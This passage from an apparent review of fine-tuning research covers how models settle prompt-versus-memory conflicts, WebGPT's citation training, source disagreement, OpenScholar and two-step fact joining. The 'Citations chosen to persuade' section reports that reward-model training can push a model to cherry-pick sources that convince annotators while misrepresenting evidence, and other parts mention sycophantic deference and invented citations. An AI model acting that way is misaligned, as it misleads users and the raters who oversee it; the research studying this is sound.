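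### The heads that settle the conflict

Pandere and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that determine which of the two answers the model gives. Earlier research had found that some attention heads in the later layers favour the answer in the prompt and others the answer in memory. Pandere and colleagues call these context heads and memory heads, though many heads do some of both.

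To find the heads that matter most, the researchers used the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers:

$$L = z_{\text{basketball}} - z_{\text{football}}$$

They estimated how much a small change in each head's output would change $L$. If slightly strengthening a head raises the score for "basketball" by 0.3 and lowers the score for "football" by 0.1, $L$ rises by 0.4, so the head favours the prompt.

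They also measured each head's role with an index:

$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|}$$

Here $c$ is how strongly the head pulls towards the answer in the prompt, and $m$ is how strongly it pulls towards the one in memory. A pure context head has an index of 1 and a pure memory head an index of −1. A head with $c = 3$ and $m = 1$ has an index of 0.5.

For each model, the researchers listed the ten strongest context heads and the ten strongest memory heads. They compared the base and tuned lists by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share nine heads, they contain eleven different heads, so the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. The average overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, while randomly chosen lists would rarely exceed about 0.05. The researchers had decided in advance to count anything above 0.6 as high, and Qwen barely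 reached that threshold.

Only two or three heads in each family switched roles, and the important heads stayed in the upper half of the network. The connections between parts of the network changed more. Among the 50 most important connections, the overlap between the base and tuned models was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen.

These measurements could have picked out heads that merely correlate with the answer. To test whether the heads influence it, the researchers took the five strongest heads of each kind and either amplified their output, replaced it with its average or set it to zero. If the heads work as labelled, the model should accept the falsehood less often when context heads are suppressed and more often when memory heads are suppressed. All 36 results, from six interventions in each of six models, went in the predicted direction. These results are not independent,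 since the interventions reused the same heads and prompts.

The next table shows the effect of replacing the five context heads' output with its average.

| Model | Change in false answers, base (points) | Change in false answers, tuned (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −31 | −10 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −41 | −12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −83 | −34 |

Doing the same to five randomly chosen heads in the upper layers changed the rate by three points or less on average. The tuned models changed less because they gave fewer false answers to begin with. In Gemma, the intervention lowered the rate to about 3 or 4% in both versions. Suppressing the memory heads had smaller effects, raising the rate by 4 to 25 points.

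### Why the researchers conclude that tuning reweights heads

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changed the influence of existing attention heads rather than building a new mechanism for settling conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory. Their evidence is that largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning, kept their roles and responded to the same interventions. If they are right, methods for steering a base model through these heads should also work on its tuned version. Their conclusion also fits Du's finding that base and tuned models process simple facts along nearly the same route.

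*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that post-training Llama 3.1 8B left the heads that retrieve an answer almost unchanged but strengthened heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. The ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. This comparison exaggerates the growth because the heads were chosen for their strength after tuning, but a line fitted to the opinion heads still shows an increase of about a third. Here tuning increased the influence of the prompt, so a tuned model may well be more sceptical of a false sentence presented on its own but more deferential to an opinion.

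The evidence that the same heads still matter is stronger than the evidence that changes in those heads caused the new behaviour. The average role index moved by only −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma, on a scale from −1 to 1. These small shifts do not obviously explain a fall of 40 to 50 points in false answers. Earlier layers may instead have changed the information that reaches the heads. A more direct test would be to put the base model's head outputs into the tuned model and check whether it starts accepting the false sentence again.

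The models were also small, with 3 to 4 billion weights, and most of the prompts were about athletes. The tuned versions had probably had other training besides SFT, so the experiment cannot establish how much of the change came from demonstrations. Measuring that requires testing a model before and after SFT alone.

### Rising and falling trust in the prompt

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three collections of instructions and answers (Tülu, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 steps, they tested the models on prompts that contradicted the models' knowledge. Some prompts contained altered biographies of real people or passages about fictional world events. Others asked for an unusual ending to a famous saying, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

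During Llama 2's training on Tülu, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the fictional events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading continued to improve, so a developer who watched only those tests would miss the decline.

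The researchers tested several explanations. The first was that the model had learned facts from the demonstrations that contradicted the test prompts. About 5% of Alpaca's examples named countries or capitals, so they removed these and tested the model on passages that gave false capitals, such as Lyon for France. The model's reliance on the passages still rose and fell.

A shortage of examples that require the model to read a supplied text does not seem to explain the pattern. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include such a text, but training on those alone produced the same result. So did training on SQuAD, although its passages always contain the answer word for word.

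The decline nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the quarter of the examples whose answers the model could best predict without the supplied text. The smaller amount of data does not explain this, since training on only 30% of Alpaca used even less data and still produced the decline.

### Violins and redundant context

Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing examples that need the supplied text from examples in which the text repeats what the model already knows. The model has to read the text to learn that Emmy loved playing the violin, but it can answer from memory if the text says the same of Einstein. When asked to list a given country's top goalscorers, the model needs to know the country to produce the first name. SFT then shows it that name while training it on the rest of the list, so it can infer the country from the name.

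Suppose attention is divided between the supplied text and the person's name. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, the score for an answer is

$$z = a\,v_{\text{text}} + (1 - a)\,v_{\text{name}}$$

where $a$ is the share of attention on the text, and the two $v$'s are the support that the text and the name give to that answer. For Emmy, let the text support "violin" with a strength of 2 and her name with 0. The model can then raise the score only by increasing $a$. For Einstein, let the text support "violin" with 2 and his name, through the model's memory, with 5. The model can now raise the score by lowering $a$.

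Early in training, the Emmy examples have the most influence, because the model gives their answers low probabilities and the loss pushes hardest on improbable tokens. If "violin" has a probability of 0.1 for Emmy and 0.6 for Einstein, the upward pushes are 0.9 and 0.4, so the model learns to read the text. Once the probabilities reach 0.95 and 0.8, the pushes are 0.05 and 0.2, and the Einstein examples can begin to move attention back towards the name.

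If this model gets the false sentence about Messi, with the same strengths and $a = 0.8$, "basketball" scores 1.6 and "football" scores 1.0, so it follows the prompt. At $a = 0.5$, the scores are 1.0 and 2.5, so it answers from memory, without needing any demonstration that teaches it to distrust the prompt.

The researchers proved that attention can reverse this way in a single-layer network over two training steps, given a suitable learning rate. In Llama 2, attention to the supplied text also rose and fell during training on Alpaca, but the researchers do not claim that this caused the change in answers. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence for their account than the proof.

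The theory also predicts that training on examples of pure recall, with no supplied text, increases the model's attention to the name. Recall Rewrite fills the training data with claims the model can recall, so it might reduce hallucinations but also make the model rely somewhat less on the prompt.

### How far the two experiments agree

Goyal's experiment shows that training on demonstrations alone can reduce a model's reliance on the prompt from its peak. But Llama 2 still ended slightly above where it started, at 35% compared with 30%, whereas Pandere's group found that tuned models relied on the prompt less than their base versions did. The prompt formats may explain the difference. Goyal's group used each dataset's instruction template, which a base model handles poorly, so some of the early rise may reflect the model learning to answer. A base model could do well on Pandere's prompts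 by copying from them.

Templates can also matter after tuning. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on supplied text, and suggests that models trained on these datasets learn to give the user's words less weight. According to the published version, tuned models lose some of their ability to use the user's text when the prompt is in the chat template. Pandere's group might therefore have got different rates with the format that chatbots use.

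The training data can also make a model rely more on the prompt. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models trained on examples with supplied text relied more on such text and less on memory. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), adding as many as eight relevant documents to the SFT examples improved Qwen3 models' answers when the models were given supporting documents. But it also made the models less accurate without documents and easier to mislead with false ones.

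Goyal and colleagues tried to keep the model relying on the prompt by adding training examples whose text contradicts known facts. With Alpaca, this helped on altered biographies but not on altered sayings, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. They also tried training only the weights that determine where attention goes. This helped on the fictional events but not on the biographies or sayings, and it could lower scores on standard tests.

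### When the prompt should win

How often a model should follow the prompt over its memory depends on what users ask. If a user pastes an article that wrongly dates parliament's move to Canberra to 1930 and asks which year the article gives, the answer is 1930, but if the user asks when parliament moved, a good answer gives 1927 and points out the discrepancy. InstructGPT's evaluation instructions likewise treated summaries differently from questions with a false premise.

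Sun and colleagues built their tests around this difference. They first identified each model's belief by asking the same question in several ways, then set tasks that required copying from a passage, answering only from the passage, answering only from memory, or giving both views. The passages agreed with the model's belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that boulders had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one might attribute them to a dance party. A further task used two retrieved passages that disagreed with each other.

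Conflict between the passage and the model's memory hardly affected copying, but it lowered performance on tasks that required knowledge. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its memory, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When it had to answer only from the passage, absurd contradictions lowered its score by about 31 points. The model therefore relied on the passage too much when asked to answer from memory and too little when asked to use only the passage.

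This also affects models that grade answers. In one of Sun's examples, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and a model asked to answer from the passage repeated the advice. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the answer matched the passage. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale that corrects for chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

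*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five larger chatbots with false sentences such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". The table shows how often they adopted the false answer. The first two result columns use about 450 facts and the last two use 100.

| Model | Sentence and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
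|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The last two columns appear to leave out answers that matched neither source. With those answers included, the rates in the last column run from about 5% to 63%.

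The results for a single sentence seriously challenge the idea that tuning generally makes models sceptical of bare claims. Many of the facts were obscure, and the chatbots answered only 40 to 62% correctly without a document. A model that does not know who directed a film has good reason to use the only evidence it has. But even for the best-known third of the facts, every chatbot except Llama adopted the false answer at least 94% of the time. The drop that Pandere's group measured may therefore depend on the size of the models, the use of very familiar facts or the use of unfinished sentences.

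A fact's familiarity mattered more once a chatbot had committed to an answer. Claude then switched to the false answer for 95.3% of the least-known third of the facts and 71.7% of the best-known third. The wording of the task had an even larger effect, but the instruction to use the model's own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors. The test therefore shows that some chatbots can ignore a document when told to, but it doesn't show whether they can recognise a false one unaided.

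Memory can also interfere with a task that clearly calls for the document. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) placed a passage that contradicted the model's knowledge among irrelevant text. As they added more irrelevant text, two tuned models increasingly answered from memory. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), models could often read a single altered value from a table but relied on remembered facts when the question required more reasoning. Instruction tuning helped Llama 3.1 8B use the tables, but what it remembered still influenced its answers.

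## WebGPT: teaching a model to find, choose and cite sources

In the experiments on conflict between the prompt and the model's memory, researchers chose the passages the model read. A chatbot with a search tool has to find its own passages and decide which parts to use. OpenAI trained a model to do this almost a year before it released ChatGPT. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web, copy passages from the pages it opened, and write an answer that cited them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

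### A search as a demonstration

WebGPT worked in a text-only browser. At each step it received the question, the passages quoted so far, a list of past actions and part of the current page. It responded with one command, such as searching, opening a link, scrolling, quoting a passage, or stopping to answer. Pretraining had not taught GPT-3 the format of these commands, so annotators demonstrated whole searches in a graphical version of the browser. SFT then trained the model to reproduce their commands.

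One question was how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The search began with the query "how to train crows to bring you gifts". The next steps were to open a page called "Gifts From Crows", quote a sentence stating that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans, and return to the search results. The quote is relevant but does not explain how to train a crow. With 96 actions left, the next command could open another result, such as a guide to making friends with crows.

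When a search ends, the model receives only the question and the quoted passages, and writes its answer from them. A fact it read but did not quote can appear in the answer only if the model also learned it in training.

The paper also includes a human demonstration that answers why society considers certain words bad. The annotator quoted a psychology website and Dictionary.com, and wrote about how courts treat harmful speech and where two slurs came from. Answering the same question, WebGPT relied on a public radio page and wrote that bad words tend to concern bodily functions or insult groups of people. The two answers share few facts because the choice of quotations mostly determined their content.

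The annotator also copied, with a citation, a mistake from Dictionary.com, which stated that a racist comparison went back "hundreds of centuries". That would be at least 20,000 years. SFT teaches the model such errors along with the facts.

Nakano and colleagues collected 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons, in which an annotator chose between two of the model's answers. The questions came from ELI5 for 92% of the demonstrations and 98% of the comparisons. Five of the 56 contractors produced about half of the data. Demonstrations took 15 minutes on average and comparisons took 10, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours on demonstrations and 3,600 on comparisons.

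Annotators who compared answers judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable quoted source or was common knowledge. They did not have to research the facts themselves, unlike Google's contractors, who complained about having to check claims outside their expertise under a time limit. They were to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, then to whether it addressed the core question. They could also record how much they trusted each source, but training used only their final choice between the answers.

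### What imitation achieved and what selection added

The researchers used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, to test the model trained only on demonstrations. Because the model wrote long answers, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3 to extract short ones from them. This combination got 69.5% of the questions right, compared with 58.7% for a copy of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the same questions without WebGPT's answers. Learning to imitate searches thus let GPT-3 look up facts that it could not recall, so SFT did not have to store them in its weights.

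The researchers then used the comparisons to train a reward model. For each question $q$, the largest model carried out 64 separate searches and wrote 64 answers, and the system returned the one with the highest score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1, \ldots, a_{64}\}} r(q, a)$$

This selection leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. It can also make up for an unlucky search, since one of the 64 attempts may have found a better page. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model helped less, and it added little when the researchers combined it with selection.

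| Model | Opponent | How often annotators preferred the model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | Imitation alone | 58% |
| Imitation with selection from 64 answers | Imitation alone | 68% |
| Imitation with selection from 64 answers | Annotators' own answers | 56% |
| Imitation with selection from 64 answers | Highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how imitation alone would have done against the annotators. On the reward model's scale, winning 68% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75 points, and winning 56% to a lead of 0.24. If all these preferences fit a single scale, the imitation model would trail the annotators by about 0.51 points and win about 37% of comparisons with them. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13 points, so matching the gain from selection would have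 taken nearly six doublings.

The model had 64 attempts at each question, while an annotator made one, and the reward model had learned to choose answers by much the same criteria that annotators applied in this test. The 56% therefore does not mean that the model had become a better researcher than the people it imitated. The two did about equally well on factual accuracy.

For the comparison with Reddit, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's citations and hired new annotators, who received only brief instructions and checked unfamiliar claims with a search engine. The researchers consider this result less meaningful because many ELI5 questions receive only a few low-effort answers, and people who post there often want an original, simple explanation rather than one they could find on the web.

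### Citations chosen to persuade

An annotator who compares answers sees the passages that the model quoted but not the ones it read and left out. Suppose WebGPT opens five pages about the claim that cutting a worm in half produces two worms. Four contradict the claim, and the model quotes only the fifth, which supports it. An annotator who does not know the subject would find the answer well supported. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure therefore gives models an incentive to pick references that annotators will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable and questions more subjective. Using a reward model to pick the most convincing of 64 answers could add to it.

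They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question, but their own test of it gave mixed results. They took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the affirming question was why the government had faked it. Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often. But the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording had no clear effect on whether they rejected or endorsed a belief.

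The test had only 60 questions, so it is weak evidence either way. Accepting a premise is also a poor sign of cherry-picking, because models that were not trained to collect citations do it too. InstructGPT, for example, accepted the premise that people should eat socks after meditating.

WebGPT sometimes relied on very poor sources. Asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged caution, replied that it had no comment. The researchers suspect that WebGPT failed because such questions differ from those on ELI5. They also point out that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so readers may rely on it too much.

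As one remedy, *WebGPT* proposes training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited several later deep research agents, which search many pages and write long reports, and still found one-sided answers in 54.7% to 94.8% of cases, depending on the system. The audit does not establish whether training on human ratings caused this.

### When the sources disagree

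Annotators' reasons for believing one source over another could serve as training data. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected such reasons in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*. They entered 1,510 unambiguous factual questions into Google and gave annotators up to ten results for each. For about a quarter of the questions, the results suggested different answers. For example, results gave the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album as July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

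One annotator per question chose the correct answer, selected reasons from a list, and explained the choice in a sentence. The most common reason was that most of the results supported the answer. Annotators also cited the trustworthiness of the source and their own knowledge, and less often the date of publication. Counting results can mislead, since several websites may have copied the same mistake. It also often gives no clear answer, because at least half of the results supported one answer in only 29% of the conflicts.

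The researchers then fine-tuned Phi-3 Medium, an instruction-tuned Microsoft model with 14 billion weights. One version learned to give the annotators' answers, and another learned to give an explanation before the answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the annotators'.

| Version of Phi-3 | Results conflict | Results agree |
|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, answer only | 42.5 | 52.0 |
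| One example in the prompt, with explanation | 43.5 | 55.8 |
| SFT on answers | 44.4 | 51.3 |
| SFT on explanations and answers | 47.3 | 57.3 |

Training on explanations raised the score on conflicting results by 2.9 points over training on answers alone. Only about 200 test questions had conflicts, so this is a gain of about six questions. The gain was twice as large when the results agreed, so the model probably learned something more general from the explanations than how to settle a disagreement, such as reading the results more carefully before answering.

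A prompt with one worked explanation also did almost as well as training by a more lenient measure. On conflicting results, its answers scored 59.6 for word overlap, the same as after SFT on explanations. Part of the benefit of training may therefore lie in the exact wording of the answers. The reference answers are also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 50 questions and agreed with the annotators' choice in 88% of them.

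### Combining many papers

A question about a field of research may need ten papers rather than one web page. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, built a system that answers such questions from a collection of 45 million open-access papers. It works in four steps:

1. A search model finds passages that may be relevant, and a second model ranks them.
2. A language model drafts an answer with citations to the best passages.
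3. The same model writes up to three comments on the draft, such as that it covers only one type of experiment, and revises the answer, searching again if necessary.
4. It checks that statements needing a citation have one, and adds any that are missing.

The researchers used this process to produce training data for a smaller model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote questions from the abstracts of 10,000 papers, then answered them by following the steps above. It also rated the answers and kept only those that scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for both organisation and accuracy. Using one model for both jobs is risky, because a model that misreads a paper when writing may misread it again when checking.

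The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 130,000 examples. These included comments on drafts and revisions as well as finished answers, so that the small model would also learn to criticise and correct its own work. Half of the examples came from existing general-purpose instruction data, and the scientific half drew partly on another existing collection. Any human-written answers came from these collections. A model wrote the new demonstrations of how to combine papers, a task for which WebGPT's developers would have hired annotators.

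Experts with PhDs or in doctoral programmes wrote the test instead. They supplied 2,967 questions and wrote full answers to 108 of them without using language models. Writing each question with its answer took 56 minutes on average. At that rate, 10,000 demonstrations would have taken more than 9,000 hours.

To measure the effect of training, Asai and colleagues put the untrained Llama 3.1 8B into the same system. They scored citations by combining precision $P$, the share of citations that support their statement and are needed, with recall $R$, the share of statements needing support that have it:

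$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A precision of 60% and a recall of 40%, for example, give a score of 48%. On computer science questions, the trained model scored 47.9% and the untrained one 42.3%. Removing the step that ranks passages lowered the trained model's score to 28.2%, a much larger drop than the one from leaving out training. Training mattered more when the model had to read many passages. The untrained model got worse with more than ten, while the trained one still did well with twenty.

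Sixteen experts then compared the system's answers with those 108. Twelve of them had also helped write the human answers, but none judged answers to their own questions. They preferred the small model's answers in 51% of cases and the human ones in 37%, and rated the rest as ties. With GPT-4o as the writer, the system won 70%, while GPT-4o without the search system won only 32%. The experts liked the system's broader coverage, but its answers were at least twice as long as the human ones. When the researchers had GPT-4o shorten 50 of its answers to roughly human length, experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases, so length does not explain the result.

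### Whether the sources support the claims

A chatbot can cite a work that does not exist. In Asai's tests, GPT-4o without a search tool invented 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% in biomedicine. OpenScholar invented none, because it cites passages it has retrieved. WebGPT's browser similarly accepted a quotation only if the text appeared on the current page.

Models that write out quotations themselves may change them. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the source exactly, compared with 42% of those from Mistral Small 4. Of 100 unmatched excerpts used to test an automatic classifier, 37 differed only in formatting, 44 were faithful paraphrases and 19 contained fabricated text.

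A real passage may still not support the claim attached to it. *DeepTRACE* measured citation accuracy of 40% to 68% in three search engines that write answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and others in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Failure rates are higher for whole responses because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. If a response had ten statements, each with an independent 90% chance of being supported, it would have only about a 35% chance of being fully supported.

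The result also depends on who or what checks the citations. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), three automatic checkers examined the same 300 sentences. When one checker marked citations as unsupported, another accepted 60% to 80% of them. A system with 70% accuracy in one study may therefore be no worse than one with 90% in another.

Chatbots sometimes find the evidence for a claim but fail to cite it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 14% to 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rested on pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back clinical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 did so fully for 37.1% of its claims. The share rose to 85.1% when another model looked for the missing evidence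 in the sections Claude had read, so Claude had usually read what it needed but had not quoted enough for a reader to check the claim.

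## Two-step questions: whether fine-tuning teaches a model to join facts

OpenScholar's language model combined passages in its prompt. A model that answers from memory may have to combine facts from separate training texts. For example, the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" follows from the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing.

A model can answer a two-step question in two ways. It can write out the intermediate step, as in "Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing", which researchers call chain-of-thought. Once it has written "Hay", it only has to recall where she was born. If it recalls each fact 90% of the time, independently of the other, it gets about 81% of such questions right. The model can also answer "Showing" immediately, but then its layers have to identify Hay and retrieve her birthplace before it produces its first word.

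### Invented couples

Questions about real people are hard to use as tests, because the model may have read the answer to the whole question in pretraining. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore invented 693 people, each with a spouse and a city where the spouse was born. For 450 of these people, the training data included both separate facts and the two-step question, answered both directly and with the intermediate step written out. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-step questions for the test. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set had 68,580 examples.

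The four models fine-tuned were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all already instruction-tuned. Every model learned the separate facts and did well on the test questions when it wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance. In the two open models, the loss on the correct city was about the same as on a city chosen at random from the other answers, so training had not made the correct answer even slightly more likely.

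The order in which the network stores the facts probably doesn't explain the failure on its own. If Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But a random arrangement would put about half the pairs in the right order, and the models did much worse than that. Balesni and colleagues also trained the marriages into the early layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into later ones, which did not help. Adding a loss that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in its middle layers did not help either. The model learned to do this for the people in its two-step training questions but not for the others.

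### When joining succeeds

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document, but it may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing without joining the facts. Its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put facts about ten other couples between the two facts. The model also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts mixed in with those about ten other couples.

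The most informative success came from questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B sets of about 20 invented facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. When it wrote only the answer, it got about 20% of the two-step questions right. Since it knew both facts in at most 65% of cases, it apparently joined them in roughly three in ten of those. This fine-tuning contained no two-step questions, so the model must already have been able to join facts.

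Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails because it learns "Hay" as an output when it learns about the marriage, but needs "Hay" as an input to find the birthplace. They could not explain why one real fact made such a difference.

In a later paper, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch on invented symbols. The training data contained every individual fact but used only some of them in two-step questions. The researchers then tested the networks on new combinations of facts.

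| First fact used in two-step training | Second fact used in two-step training | Accuracy on new two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Partial improvement, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The second fact matters more because the network recalls single facts in its lower layers. When the model is asked where Hay was born, the lower layers find "Showing" and the upper layers pass it to the output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up her birthplace. They learn to do this only for facts that appeared as the second step in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the missing facts, accuracy in the last two rows improved substantially, although this extra training contained no two-step questions.

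The invented couples in the test match the last row of the table. The programming languages would match the second row if facts about their creators had already appeared in longer chains during pretraining, which is plausible for well-known languages. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) also found that a standard network answered almost no two-step questions if the linking name had not appeared in any two-step training example.

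On this account, a fact learned in SFT is not inherently different from one learned in pretraining. Zhang's networks failed in the same way, though they had no separate fine-tuning stage. A demonstration that only states where Hay was born prepares the model to answer that question, while pretraining may show a well-known fact in many settings. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) concludes that exposure during pretraining limits a model's ability to join facts. It used a similar design, in which some invented people appeared in statements that joined facts during pretraining and others appeared only in separate biographies.

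Pretraining does not guarantee success either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens, on two-step questions about three people's birth years. The prompt contained all the facts, and guessing would score 33.3%. The best models reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

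### How accuracy grows with more examples

Chatbots can usually write out their steps, and training can make them better at it. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models on two-step questions about real people and works. In one, the model must name the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The example answer used in training first identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, then gives her position.

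Accuracy kept rising after formatting errors had levelled off. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers that the researchers' fitted curves predict for school mathematics and two-step questions. The last column for each task corresponds to its full training set.

| Base model | Maths, 100 examples | Maths, 1,000 | Maths, 7,500 | Two-step, 100 | Two-step, 1,000 | Two-step, 2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
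| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 15 | 21 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44 | 61 | 82 | 37 | 47 | 53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 47 | 62 | 21 | 29 | 34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53 | 69 | 86 | 41 | 54 | 61 |

Accuracy gains shrink steadily as training examples are added. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, training on ten times as many examples multiplies accuracy by about 1.37. The choice of base model matters at least as much as the number of examples, since Llama 3 70B does better after 100 two-step examples than the 8B version does after 2,700. The two-step test had only 100 questions, so small differences in its scores mean little.

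The researchers had GPT-4o label the wrong answers to find out what kinds of error were disappearing. The total number of errors followed the number of reasoning errors more closely than the number of formatting errors, particularly on two-step questions.

They then tested whether this practice helped with new facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote a direct and a two-step question about each. For example, one direct question was which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, and the two-step question was who that artist's father was. They either fine-tuned the model on the events or put the relevant event in the prompt.

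| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned on events, direct | Fine-tuned on events, two-step | Event in prompt, direct | Event in prompt, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65 | 37 | 49 | 34 |
| After practice on older two-step questions | 81 | 55 | 86 | 71 |

Some of this gain must come from learning to answer questions in the expected way. To estimate how much, the researchers trained another copy on LIMA's thousand general answers. With the event in the prompt, this copy got 48 of the two-step questions right, compared with 34 for the base model and 71 for the model trained on two-step questions. General training in answering questions therefore seems to explain less than half of the gain.

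But the practice also raised the score on direct questions from 8 to 32 before the model received any of the news. The practice data contained none of these events, so the model must have become better at using what it knew or at guessing.

### A thousand worked solutions

Competition mathematics problems require much longer chains of steps. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, each with a long written solution from Google's Gemini. They chose the questions from a pool of 59,029 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

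They also controlled how long the model reasoned. If it tried to stop early, they could add "Wait" and let it continue. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", and after "Wait" it counted again and found three.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With reasoning extended | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

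AIME and MATH500 contain competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science. Fine-tuning raised the number of AIME problems solved from 8 to 15 out of only 30, and the extra reasoning added two more. *It's Not That Simple* (Wu, 2025) found that the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came mostly from comparing it with reasoning that the researchers had cut short, and much less from adding "Wait".

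Training on the whole pool of 59,000 examples gave about the same scores as training on the selected 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues infer that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that SFT activated this ability, a view they compare to LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis. An automatic grader found only 53.6% of the training solutions correct. This offers some support for their view, since the model seems to have learned to work through problems at length even from solutions with wrong answers.

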